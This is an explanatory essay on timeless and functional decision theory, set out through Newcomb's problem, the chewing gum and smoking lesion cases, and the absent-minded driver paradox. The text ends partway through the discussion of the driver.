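# Timeless decision theory and Newcomb's problem: can one decision settle every instance of a choice at once?

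## What is Newcomb's problem, and why do the standard theories disagree?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out in 2010. Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose among the available acts. The usual rule is to maximize expected utility, which means the agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the act with the highest total. The standard theories disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, while causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would cause. Under TDT, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract procedure it runs, both in its own head and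 anywhere else that procedure runs, such as in a simulation of the agent. TDT rests on the premise that one decision settles all of those outputs together, which is called joint choice.

The main argument for that premise comes from a puzzle about two boxes, on which EDT and CDT give opposite advice.

### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A Predictor has already examined the agent and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The Predictor has a good record, and the agent knows all of this.

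| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists conditions that most people who have worked on the problem would accept. The Predictor is part of the physical world and can't look into the future. The agent has plenty of time to think after the Predictor has filled the boxes, and may change its mind during that time. Only the money from this single round counts, so the agent gains nothing by building a reputation for later rounds.

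The case for taking both boxes is an argument from dominance. One act dominates another if, holding the rest of the world fixed, it is never worse and sometimes better. Two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column of the table, so the agent doesn't need to know which column it is in to choose.

Dominance reasoning can go wrong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat the result as fixed when studying would affect it. Two-boxers reply that they are not making this mistake, because nothing the agent does now can change whether the money is in the box.

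The case for taking one box starts from the Predictor's record. Let R be the probability that the forecast is correct, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. An agent who takes one box finds the million with probability R. An agent who takes both is sure of the $1,000 and finds the million only if the Predictor made a mistake, which has probability 1 − R. So the expected values are:

One box: R × 1,000,000

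Both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Neal calculates that at R = 0.9, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. One-boxing is worth more whenever 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, so the Predictor only needs to be slightly better than a coin flip, with R above 0.5005. The threshold is this low because the million is a thousand times the guaranteed $1,000. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, R would have to exceed 0.55.

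This low threshold doesn't fit well with how people tend to think about the case. Nozick thought it crucial that the Predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. But at 0.6, the expected value of taking one box is $600,000, compared with $401,000 for taking both. Neal, who argues for two-boxing with any ordinary Predictor, thinks Nozick misjudged people here and that many would still take one box. The expected-value argument favors one box at both 99% and 51% accuracy, so someone who takes one box at 99% but both at 51% must be persuaded partly by something about near-certainty.

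That something could be the agent's knowledge of itself. R describes the Predictor's record with people in general, while the agent needs a probability based on everything it knows about its own case. If the Predictor is right nine times in ten, an agent with an unusual history might suspect that it is among the one in ten the Predictor gets wrong. At 99.99% accuracy, that suspicion is much harder to maintain. Neal therefore makes it a condition of the problem that nothing the agent knows about itself should change its estimate of the Predictor's accuracy, given the choice it makes. Without that condition, the agent can't simply use R in its calculation.

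Some one-boxers think a Predictor who is certain to be right would settle the dispute in favor of taking one box, since the choice then seems to be between a million and a thousand. Causal decision theorists disagree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, an agent who takes one box and gets the million would still have done better by taking both.

Nozick reported that people "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem," each half finding its own answer obvious. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the wiki article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one.

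### EDT, CDT and surgery on a diagram

The two arguments correspond to two general rules. Write A for the agent's act, a for a particular option, and U for the utility that results. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, sets the rules side by side:

EDT: choose the a that maximizes E(U | A = a)

CDT: choose the a that maximizes E(U(a))

E stands for expected value, an average weighted by probability. In the first line, the average covers the cases in which the agent actually does a. In the second, U(a) is the utility the agent would get if something outside the situation set the act to a, and the average covers all cases, including those in which the agent would have done something else. Both rules use the agent's own degrees of belief as probabilities.

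*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a paper on TDT's successor, gives an example in which the two averages differ widely. A sensible person can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she picked up the $1, we can infer that she probably had a good reason; perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she took the $1 *instead* of the $100, with everything else unchanged, she would be $99 poorer. E(U | A = a) reflects the first kind of reasoning and E(U(a)) the second.

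To compute E(U(a)), one needs to know what stays fixed when the act changes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way of working this out with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to determine the second. For Newcomb's problem, three variables are enough:

**Act ← Agent's earlier state → Opaque box**

The agent's state at the time of the examination influences what the agent later does. It also influences what the Predictor finds, and therefore what goes into the box. The act does not affect what is in the box. The payoff is whatever the box holds, plus $1,000 if the agent takes both boxes.

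Suppose first that we *learn* that the agent took one box. This is evidence that the agent's earlier state was probably the one-boxing sort, in which case the Predictor probably noticed and filled the box. We reason backward along one arrow, from the choice to the earlier state, and then forward along the other, from that state to the prediction. This raises the probability of a full box to R, which is the probability EDT uses.

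Surgery is a different operation. To evaluate one-boxing by surgery, delete the equation by which the earlier state determines the act, which amounts to erasing the arrow into "Act." Then write "one box" in as the value of the act by hand and recompute only what lies downstream of it:

**Act = one box    Agent's earlier state → Opaque box**

Because we now set the act ourselves, it carries no information about the earlier state. The probability of a full box therefore stays at p, the agent's estimate before considering either option. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so CDT's formula gives the same result as the dominance argument.

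Suppose R = 0.9 and an agent initially thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, so p is one half. Under conditioning, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Under surgery, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. The agent has the same beliefs in both calculations. The theories differ only in whether supposing "I take one box" should preserve the correlation between act and forecast.

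CDT can also be stated without diagrams. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do this, that state would obtain." Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this into a full theory in 1978. They described the quantity that EDT maximizes as the act's value as news, rather than how well it helps the agent get what it wants. Lewis preferred to average over hypotheses about what depends causally on what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold, and they all recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

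### Chewing gum

A one-boxer might object that CDT discards useful information by cutting an arrow, since the correlation is real and the agent knows about it. The standard reply is to give a case where following the correlation looks foolish. Yudkowsky uses a version about chewing gum.

Suppose a medical study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. That sounds like a reason to stop chewing. Then a second study identifies a gene that most gum-chewers carry, and reports the death rates separately for people with and without it:

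| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Among people with the gene, chewers do better than abstainers. The same is true among people without it. Gum protects against abscesses, if only somewhat, and the first study pointed the other way because the gene causes both the chewing and most of the deaths. (Statisticians know this kind of reversal as Simpson's paradox.)

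The size of the misleading correlation depends on how common the gene is in each group. Suppose 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers carry it. The death rate among chewers is then 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 81%. Among abstainers it is 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11%, or about 20%. An agent who knows these figures but nothing about its own genes, and who applies EDT's formula directly, will not chew gum, because its chance of dying is about 61 percentage points lower conditional on abstaining.

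But abstaining doesn't remove the gene. If the agent has it, giving up gum raises the risk of death from 89% to 99%. If the agent lacks it, the risk rises from 8% to 11%. A doctor who had seen the agent's test results would recommend gum either way. Surgery leads to the same recommendation. It cuts the arrow from the gene to chewing, keeps the arrow from chewing to the abscess, and averages each row of the table using the agent's prior belief about the gene. If that belief is 50%, chewing carries a 48.5% risk of death and abstaining a 55% risk. Chewing has the lower risk at every other value of the belief too.

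The older and better-known case of this kind is the smoking lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms introduced in 1980. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The payoffs are chosen to match the two boxes, with a large prize that the agent's act can't influence and a small sure gain that correlates with missing the prize. Although the two problems share this structure, Sjölander describes the smoking lesion as relatively uncontroversial and Newcomb's problem as far more controversial.

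Defenders of EDT have a fairly good reply, known as the "tickle defense," which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. Presumably the gene works by giving people a craving for gum, and an agent can notice whether it has that craving before it decides anything. The craving is what carries the evidence about the gene, so once the agent has taken it into account, chewing adds no further evidence, and EDT recommends the gum too. This defense relies on the gene acting through something the agent can feel, which the story doesn't guarantee. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the version of EDT that chews for this reason takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is a drawback for anyone who liked EDT because it one-boxes.

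So the two cases seem to call for the same treatment. In each, a hidden fact from the past largely determines the outcome. The act can't change that fact, one act is better whatever the fact is, and the correlation favors the other act. Gibbard and Harper argued that, to be consistent, a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain from smoking. Anyone who wants to both take one box and chew the gum, as TDT recommends, has to find a difference between the cases that matters to the choice.

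Nozick saw this in 1969. He favored taking both boxes, though he suspected that an adequate solution would have to go much deeper than his own. His paper also included two examples with hereditary or medical correlations, one about a vaccine and one about two brothers, and he assumed that his readers would follow dominance in both. He noticed that Newcomb's problem is peculiar in one way, because the explanation of why the money is in the box refers to the agent's act, through the Predictor's belief about what the agent would do. He left open whether this was enough to justify treating the problem differently, and asked one-boxers what difference between Newcomb's problem and the other examples makes it right to follow dominance in those and wrong to follow it here.

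## How does timeless decision theory argue for taking one box?

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, answers Nozick by looking at what the forecast depends on. A good Predictor has to work out where the agent's reasoning leads, which a gene doesn't do. Yudkowsky accepts that the agent's act can't cause the money to be in the box, but he argues that ordinary causal diagrams leave out the result of a calculation on which both the act and the forecast depend. He introduces the idea with a case that involves no choice.

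### Two calculators

Suppose one calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune. At 5PM on Tuesday each will compute 678 × 987 and display the result, too close together in time for any signal to pass between them. An observer inspects every transistor in both beforehand but doesn't work out the product. A reliable source tells the observer only that it is either 669,186 or 669,168.

The observer should give each answer a probability of 50% and expect the displays to match. Yudkowsky shows this with bets. A ticket that pays $10 if the display in Mongolia shows 669,186 is worth buying for $1, and so is a ticket that pays $10 if the display on Neptune shows 669,168. But a ticket that pays $100 if both happen isn't worth ten cents. If the displays were independent, both would happen a quarter of the time and the ticket would be worth $25.

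An ordinary causal diagram implies that they are independent. In such a diagram, if neither of two events causes the other, any correlation between them must come from a common cause, and it should vanish for someone who knows the common causes completely. Statisticians say that the causes "screen off" one event from the other. Suppose someone photocopies a letter and posts the copies to Mars and Venus. If we haven't read the letter, we can learn what is in one envelope by opening the other. If we read it before it was copied, we learn nothing new about one envelope by opening the other.

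The calculators do not fit this pattern. Their common cause is the factory that made them, and the observer has inspected everything the factory produced. The displays still correlate even though the observer has no physical facts left to discover.

Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, does the algebra for a similar case, in which Mayan engineers and Song dynasty cartographers, with no contact between them, build machines that multiply the same two large numbers. Write s₁ and s₂ for the physical states of the machines and o₁ and o₂ for their outputs. The ordinary diagram gives

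P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂)

Under this formula, someone who has inspected both machines and then sees an odd third digit on the Chinese one should still assign a 50% probability to an even third digit on the Mayan one, though the correct probability is practically zero.

Yudkowsky's repair is to add a node for the result of the calculation itself:

**Factory → Calculator in Mongolia → Display in Mongolia ← Result of 678 × 987**

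**Factory → Calculator on Neptune → Display on Neptune ← Result of 678 × 987**

The factory and the result each appear twice only because the diagram takes two lines. The result is a *latent* node, meaning nobody observes it directly. The observer learns its value by looking at something below it, such as one of the displays, and can then infer what the other display shows.

Yudkowsky argues that it makes sense to give a probability to a fixed number, such as the value of 678 × 987, because people have to act on such questions. Suppose someone must choose between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who hasn't done the multiplication picks the first gamble, even though the product is in fact 669,186 and they would be shot. The choice shows a degree of belief, and a decision theory needs some number to represent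 it.

Yudkowsky says only that our uncertainty about a calculation behaves like uncertainty about a cause, not that numbers physically move electrons. The new node is needed because the observer can't see every consequence of what it already knows. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would calculate the product from what it knows about the transistors and wouldn't need the node.

### Andy at 7AM and at 8AM

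The next step replaces the calculator with Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer, so an experimenter can copy him exactly and replay his surroundings. Andy arrives at 7AM, and the experimenter copies him and runs the copy through the whole experiment, including a recording which announces that the opaque box already either holds $1,000,000 or is empty. The experimenter then puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the copy takes only that box, and leaves it empty if the copy takes both. At 8AM Andy hears the same recording, which is now true, and chooses.

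This is Newcomb's problem with the Predictor's method specified. Nothing Andy does at 8AM can affect the box, so it still has the feature two-boxers rely on. But unless the hardware fails, the forecast must be right, just as two working calculators must agree on 678 × 987.

Yudkowsky's diagram for the case looks like this:

**Andy at 7AM → Andy's choice at 8AM ← Output of Andy's decision procedure**

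**Andy at 7AM → Simulated choice ← Output of Andy's decision procedure**

**Simulated choice → Opaque box**

A decision procedure is an abstract computation that takes a decision problem and returns a choice. Andy at 8AM and the simulation are two physical instances of the same procedure. The payoff depends on what is in the opaque box and on Andy's choice at 8AM.

The arrows out of "Andy at 7AM" are there because decisions have causes. Yudkowsky points out that this is why medical researchers flip coins to assign patients to treatments. A researcher's own choices would tend to depend on things that also affect the patients' health.

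A reasoner with unlimited computing power could explain why the two choices match using these arrows alone, but an ordinary observer also needs the node for the output. Even if an observer has scanned Andy completely at 7AM, and the scan contains everything that will determine his choice, the observer still has to run the computation or find a shortcut through it to learn what he will choose. Until then, the observer doesn't know what Andy will do but is sure that Andy and the simulation will do the same thing, so knowing the starting state hasn't removed the correlation. Andy is in the same position while he deliberates, since he could read his own source code at 7:30 and still have to think the problem through.

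Anyone who uses this diagram, including Andy, must assign the same probability to Andy taking one box as to the box being full. For example, if they think he is 60% likely to take one box, they must think the box is 60% likely to be full.

To turn beliefs into a decision, TDT uses surgery, as CDT does, but it sets the *output of the procedure* instead of the physical act. Both choices and the contents of the box depend on that output, so the agent recomputes all of them.

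| Output set by hand | Simulation | Opaque box | Andy at 8AM | Andy receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Takes one | Full | Takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Takes both | Empty | Takes both | $1,000 |

The combinations worth $1,001,000 and $0 are no longer possible, because each would require the two instances to give different outputs. With a forecaster who is right 99% of the time, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate an expected $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, assuming the errors don't otherwise change how the prediction depends on the agent's procedure. EDT, which conditions on the act, gives the same two figures.

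### The argument step by step

Set out as premises and conclusions, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Andy at 8AM and the simulation run the same decision procedure on the same input.
2. A computation with a fixed input has the same output wherever it runs without error.
3. So Andy and the simulation make the same choice. (From 1 and 2.)
4. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the simulation takes one box, and is empty if the simulation takes both.
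5. While he is deciding, Andy doesn't know what his procedure will return.
6. *Joint choice:* to evaluate an option, Andy should suppose that his procedure returns it, and should let the output of every instance vary together with that supposition.
7. Evaluated in this way, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. (From 3, 4 and 6.)
8. Andy should take the option with the highest value, so he should take one box.

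A causal decision theorist can accept the first five steps. Step 3 is the claim that the two choices will in fact match, which is no stranger than two calculators giving the same answer. A two-boxer at 8AM can agree that the simulation has taken both boxes and that the opaque box is empty, and add that leaving the $1,000 behind wouldn't have filled it. The dispute is about step 6, the rule for what to hold fixed when Andy considers an option he may not take.

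Yudkowsky writes more than once that a person can use timeless diagrams to work out probabilities without following a timeless rule for acting. So the calculator example can support the shared node, and hence steps 1 to 5, without settling which node the agent should operate on.

An early objection, raised in the discussion around Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, was that TDT assumes its conclusion by making all the instances change together. Yudkowsky replied that the rules for causal diagrams require this. He argued that the agent's act and the filling of the box correlate, neither causes the other, and inspecting the starting states doesn't remove the correlation. They must therefore have an unobserved common parent, and the only candidate left is the output of the computation. He invited critics to produce another diagram that fits the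 same facts.

That is a good reply to anyone who doubts the node, but it is less effective against someone who accepts the node and still performs surgery on the act. That person can draw Yudkowsky's full diagram, cut both arrows into "Andy's choice at 8AM," and get CDT's answer, so step 6 needs a separate argument.

### One computation with two answers

Yudkowsky supports step 6 by arguing that CDT asks the agent to imagine a contradiction. He describes a causal decision theorist called Bob, who has watched a thousand games without seeing the Predictor make a mistake. When the next player takes only the opaque box, Bob confidently predicts that it holds a million dollars. But on his own turn, Bob reasons that the Predictor has already moved, so the opaque box would be just as empty if he took it alone as if he took both.

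Here Bob imagines his own procedure returning "one box" even though the simulation of that procedure returned "both boxes." But they are the same computation. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 comes to 669,186 in one place and 669,168 in another. He allows that people can reason sensibly about claims that turn out to be impossible, as mathematicians did when they explored what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, before they knew whether it was true. But Bob can see the inconsistency while he is imagining it.

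Bob also treats himself as an exception. He used one causal diagram to predict a thousand other players correctly, but he uses a different one for his own decision, with the arrows into the act removed. Yudkowsky asks why the diagram that worked for everyone else should stop working for Bob.

He illustrates the cost with a bet. Suppose the Predictor has filled the opaque box in 63 of the last 100 games, and Bob, while deciding, thinks his own has a 63% chance of being full whatever he does. Bob can also press a third button, which takes both boxes and bets $100 that the opaque box is full, returning $500 if it is. He calculates that the bet will gain him $215 on average (0.63 × $500 − $100), so he presses the button. The Predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes and left the opaque one empty, so Bob loses his $100.

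A more self-aware causal theorist avoids this loss. If Bob knows he is going to take both boxes, he should be nearly certain that the opaque box is empty, so he will turn the bet down. Yudkowsky grants this but adds that Bob still couldn't test his theory by taking just one box once out of curiosity, because as soon as he planned to do so, he would have to revise what he expected from both options. By contrast, a timeless agent who tries taking both boxes finds the $1,000 it had already calculated for that choice.

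Yudkowsky gives the causal theorist a reply that weakens the charge of contradiction: imagine that some outside force, unknown to the Predictor, presses the button for "one box." Bob is then supposing that something overrode his procedure's answer, rather than that the procedure returned a different one. This is like pasting a false number over a calculator's display, which doesn't contradict arithmetic, so surgery on the act doesn't have to describe one computation with two outputs.

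The rest of the charge turns on which supposition suits someone who is deciding. Nothing will override Andy at 8AM. His procedure will produce his choice, and he is asking what it should return. It is odd to answer that question by imagining a case in which his procedure doesn't determine his act, and this is the best support that the 2010 paper gives to step 6. A causal theorist can still answer that Andy is choosing an act and that the simulation isn't one of its effects. Yudkowsky admits that TDT, too, makes the agent imagine something impossible, since the agent considers several outputs and a deterministic procedure has only one. In his view, the difference is that a timeless agent doesn't yet know which outputs are impossible.

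### Chewing gum under the same rule

The method must also allow the agent to chew gum, or it would be no improvement on EDT. Yudkowsky first asks how the correlation between chewing and the gene could survive. In a population of causal decision theorists, everyone who had read the research would chew gum, with or without the gene, so chewing would no longer indicate anything. To preserve the correlation, he imagines a population in which people without the gene follow procedure E, a simple form of EDT that doesn't use the tickle defense, and avoid gum. The gene causes its carriers to follow a different procedure, X, and they chew. Louie, who doesn't know for certain whether he has the gene, is deciding whether to chew.

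**Gene → Chewing ← Output of E, Output of X**

**Gene → Abscess ← Chewing**

If a person carries the gene, the output of X determines whether that person chews; otherwise, the output of E does. No arrow runs from X to the gene, because the output of X doesn't affect who is born with it.

Louie can now perform surgery on the output of X. Let p be his probability of having the gene. Using the death rates from the second study, his risk of death is p × 89% + (1 − p) × 11% if X returns "chew," and p × 99% + (1 − p) × 11% if X returns "don't chew." The second term is the same in both cases because without the gene Louie runs E and avoids gum whatever X returns. At p = 50%, the risks are 50% and 55%. Chewing is better whenever p is above zero, so X returns "chew."

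Once Louie finds himself choosing gum, he should still conclude that he probably has the gene. But he shouldn't think, "If only I had decided against gum, I probably wouldn't have the gene." According to Yudkowsky, this is the same mistake as Bob's, because Louie is imagining a different output of X in his own case but not in the other carriers. If X returned "don't chew" everywhere, carriers would avoid gum like everyone else, so avoiding it would be no evidence of good genes.

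So the difference Nozick asked for is that the arrows lead from the output of the agent's procedure to the contents of the box, but not to the gene. Yudkowsky also offers a check that doesn't depend on his diagrams. Before the Predictor's examination, a causal decision theorist would gladly bind himself to take one box, since this would cause the Predictor to fill it. He would have no reason to bind himself to avoid gum, so CDT itself treats the two problems differently at that earlier time.

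The gum case supports TDT less than the box case does, though, because Louie is an odd agent who has to be unsure which decision procedure he is running. In the 2009 post, Yudkowsky wrote that an agent who can't observe its own utility function is "a step outside" the theory as he had formulated it, and that an agent who *can* observe it would learn about the gene from its own desires before choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares met the same difficulty in the smoking lesion problem. Their agent doesn't know whether she likes smoking. She finds that smoking is better by p × $1,000, where p is the probability that she has the lesion and so runs the procedure she is evaluating. They conclude that the problem is "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

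Neal, who defends two-boxing, agrees that this family of theories should permit smoking even when the lesion affects the smoker's decision rule rather than the smoker's desires. Other people may share that rule, but their decisions don't matter to the smoker. Neal presents a series of cases, from the ordinary smoking lesion through this one to Newcomb's problem, and asks opponents of CDT where they start to disagree with it. It is fairly clear from the timeless diagrams that disagreement can't begin until somebody makes a forecast that depends on the agent's own procedure.

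### The missing algorithm, and functional decision theory

In section 12 of the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky describes the timeless decision procedure in words. The procedure calculates the expected utility of the world given each output that this very computation might return, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. He says he is delaying the formal algorithm because he wants to add further steps related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. (An act is ratifiable if the agent would still prefer it after learning that it had decided on it.) The paper never gives the algorithm, and its final section, which comes next, discusses free will, determinism and what it means to change the future.

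Yudkowsky had published a formula the year before, in the post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*:

TDT: choose the A that maximizes the sum, over all outcomes O, of U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would be so," and the agent evaluates it by surgery on the node for its own output. But this formula is not yet a procedure that an agent could follow. The post lists "visible incompletenesses" in how to draw the diagram, for instance when one computation reasons about another without simulating it exactly. Altair, who restates TDT as CDT applied to a diagram with the extra nodes, likewise says that nobody has an algorithm for placing those nodes.

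Functional decision theory (FDT) is TDT's successor. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), an announcement from Yudkowsky's institute, presents it as a proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares define it in the same form as CDT:

CDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the resulting utility, x is what the agent has observed, and "do" is Pearl's notation for surgery. P is the agent's probability distribution. G is a diagram of dependencies, which for FDT must include logical links as well as causal ones. FDT(P, G, x) is the node for this rule's own output on these inputs. The definition refers to itself, but this isn't a problem because the agent only needs a name for its output and doesn't have to know the value in advance.

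Yudkowsky and Soares keep the central idea from 2010 but drop the extra steps that Yudkowsky had planned, and they say that FDT has no need of ratification. They also name and define the link between instances. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behavior "subjunctively depends" on that function. This dependence is logical, which makes it different from a mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, changing the one in Paris to green would not change the color of the one in Tokyo.

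FDT also changes how the agent handles observations. The 2009 formula covers everything the agent takes as known with the phrase "rest of universe." In FDT, an agent that observes x performs surgery on the node FDT(P, G, x), and an agent that observes y performs it on FDT(P, G, y). Unlike a CDT agent, it doesn't discard the cases in which it would have observed something else. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that they would prefer the agent to choose among policies, complete rules for what to do in every situation it might meet. None of this affects the standard Newcomb's problem, because the agent sees nothing that depends on the forecast before it chooses.

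FDT thus has the explicit formula that the 2010 paper lacked, but the formula takes the diagram G as given. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out such diagrams from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of the theory. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* focuses on a related gap, the lack of a satisfactory account of conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible.

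The new definition also gives no further argument for step 6. Levinstein and Soares (2020) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT treats several implementations of one function as having identical results "even counterfactually." A causal decision theorist agrees that the results are identical in fact, but the words "even counterfactually" make joint choice part of the theory's definition.

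### Three ways of choosing at once

The claim that an agent settles several questions with one decision can mean different things, and the literature on TDT and FDT doesn't always distinguish between these meanings.

The claim can be about instances of Andy's decision procedure. The procedure runs at 8AM and also ran in the simulation, both times on the same input, and Andy chooses as if he were setting the output of both runs. Step 6 of the argument depends on this idea, called joint choice.

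The claim that one decision settles every instance can also apply across different situations. Suppose the opaque box were made of glass. Andy might then see a million dollars in it or see nothing, and his procedure could return a different answer in each case. An agent who settles both responses together is choosing a policy. Yudkowsky's calculator argument doesn't extend to policies. He distinguishes an algorithm such as multiplication, whose output varies with its input, from a computation such as 678 × 987, which has one fixed result, and he gives a node to the computation. Since Andy and the simulation hear the same recording, the argument for one-boxing needs only one such node and doesn't involve policies.

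Finally, it can be a claim about options. Andy compares taking one box with taking both, although his procedure will return only one of these and couldn't have returned the other. Step 7 requires this comparison because it assigns a dollar value to each output. But the comparison doesn't determine what Andy should hold fixed as he considers each option. Someone could accept that the comparison makes sense and still reject step 6 by holding the simulation's choice fixed for both options.

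## Can one choice settle what every copy of the agent does?

In joint choice, step 6 of the argument for one-boxing, Andy treats his own act and the simulation's as a single decision. This idea is hard to judge from Newcomb's problem alone, since people disagree about the right answer. Economists have studied a simpler case, with no Predictor, in which one person faces the same choice twice and can't tell the two occasions apart. The best plan in that case is easy to calculate in advance, so we can check whether an agent's reasoning when acting agrees with it.

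### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man who sits in a bar late at night and plans his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

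He can't get home by deciding firmly to exit or firmly to continue. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He does better by leaving the matter to chance. Let p be the probability that he continues when he comes to an exit, with a fresh random draw each time. It has to be the same p at both exits, because he can't tell them apart. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

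4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25. The best plan is p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

The two exits correspond to Andy and his simulation, since the driver runs the same decision procedure on the same input at each exit. Here the two instances share the probability p, but their acts can differ because he makes a new random draw at the second exit.

### Changing the plan on the road

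Suppose the driver has adopted p = 2/3 and now comes to an exit. Over many nights, he would reach the first exit every time and the second on two nights out of three. Three of every five exits he reaches are therefore first exits, so it seems natural for him to be 3/5 confident that he is at the first exit.

He now reconsiders p. If this is the first exit, the whole problem is still ahead of him and p is worth 4p − 3p². If it is the second, he gets 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing, so p is worth 4 − 3p. Weighting the two cases by his confidence in each gives

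3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, so he wants to change his plan.

| Probability of continuing | Value judged from the bar | Value judged at an exit, with confidence held at 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 8/5 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 9/5 |

If he makes the change at both exits, he will average 1 a night instead of 4/3. Yet he has learned nothing since he left the bar. He already knew he would come to an exit, and he still wants the same things.

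Piccione and Rubinstein consider this a paradox because two reasonable principles conflict. One is that a person who has chosen the best plan needn't reconsider it unless their information or preferences change. The other is that a person should always maximize expected payoff given their current beliefs. The conflict also appears without random draws. A driver who plans always to continue will think, at an exit, that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so he expects a payoff of 2 from leaving the highway and only 1 from staying on it. But if he plans always to leave, he must be at the first exit, where he ought to continue.

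### Where the reasoning fails

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. In their analysis, the driver at one exit determines only what he does there, although he knows he will reason the same way at the other. He should therefore treat his behavior at the other exit as given, work out what is best at this one, and accept a plan only if the behavior at both exits is the same.

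The plan p = 2/3 passes this test. If he exits now, he gets 0 with probability 3/5 and 4 with probability 2/5, an average of 8/5. If he continues now and this is the first exit, he will reach the second, where the plan gives him 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 2. If this is already the second exit, continuing gives him 1. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. Since the two acts are equally good, he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other value of p passes, because he would do better to continue now if he expected to continue at the other exit with probability below 2/3, and better to exit now if he expected to continue there with probability above 2/3.

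The driver who switched to 1/3 was inconsistent because he let p change at both exits at once but kept the confidence of 3/5 that he had calculated from the old p. In the draft paper *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) identifies this as a mistake in the original calculation. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second exit on one night in three, so he should be 3/4 confident that he is at the first.

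Correcting the confidence afterward doesn't solve the problem. With a confidence of 3/4, the same formula recommends p = 1/2, which changes the confidence and so leads to another p. The process settles at p = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein show that this is the only plan the driver would never want to revise if he thinks he controls both exits. It is worth about 1.19 when judged from the bar, still less than 4/3.

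Suppose instead that his confidence changes along with p as he compares the options. His confidence in being at the first exit is then 1/(1 + p), and Schwarz shows that the expected payoff becomes

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p)

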